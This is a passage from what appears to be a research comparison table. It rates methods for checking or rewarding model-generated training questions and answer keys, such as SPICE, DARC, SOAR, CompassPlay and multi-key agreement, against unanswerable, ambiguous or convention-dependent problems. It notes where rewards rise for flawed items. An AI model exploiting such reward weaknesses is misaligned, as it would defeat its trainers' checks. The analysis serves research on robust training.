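| Answer comes from a document (SPICE) | Little help without a check that the document contains the answer | May settle the key, but not the question | Fixes the key, but solvers still differ |
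| Answers written with the document must agree (DARC) | Rejects most invented flips, but keeps unknowable facts | Passes if the document supplies the missing detail | Passes if the document supplies the convention |
| Lower reward for "too hard" (Ask-E training) | Small effect | Works if answers scatter widely | No effect with two answers |
| Reward for disagreement (*Beyond Uncertainty*) | Increases the reward | Usually increases the reward | Increases the reward |
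| Reward for measured improvement (SOAR) | Zero on average, but noisy | Near zero | Positive only if the convention helps on reference problems |
| Reward for gradient alignment (CompassPlay) | Zero for a fair coin, probably small for a biased one | Probably small | Positive only if the convention matches the reference solutions |
| Three keys from one model agree | Rejects 75% if the key model guesses evenly | Works if the key model switches readings | No effect |
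| Three keys from different models agree | Rejects 75% if they guess evenly, and often more than one model's keys if their habits differ | Works if the models choose different readings | Rejects some, fewer if the models share conventions |
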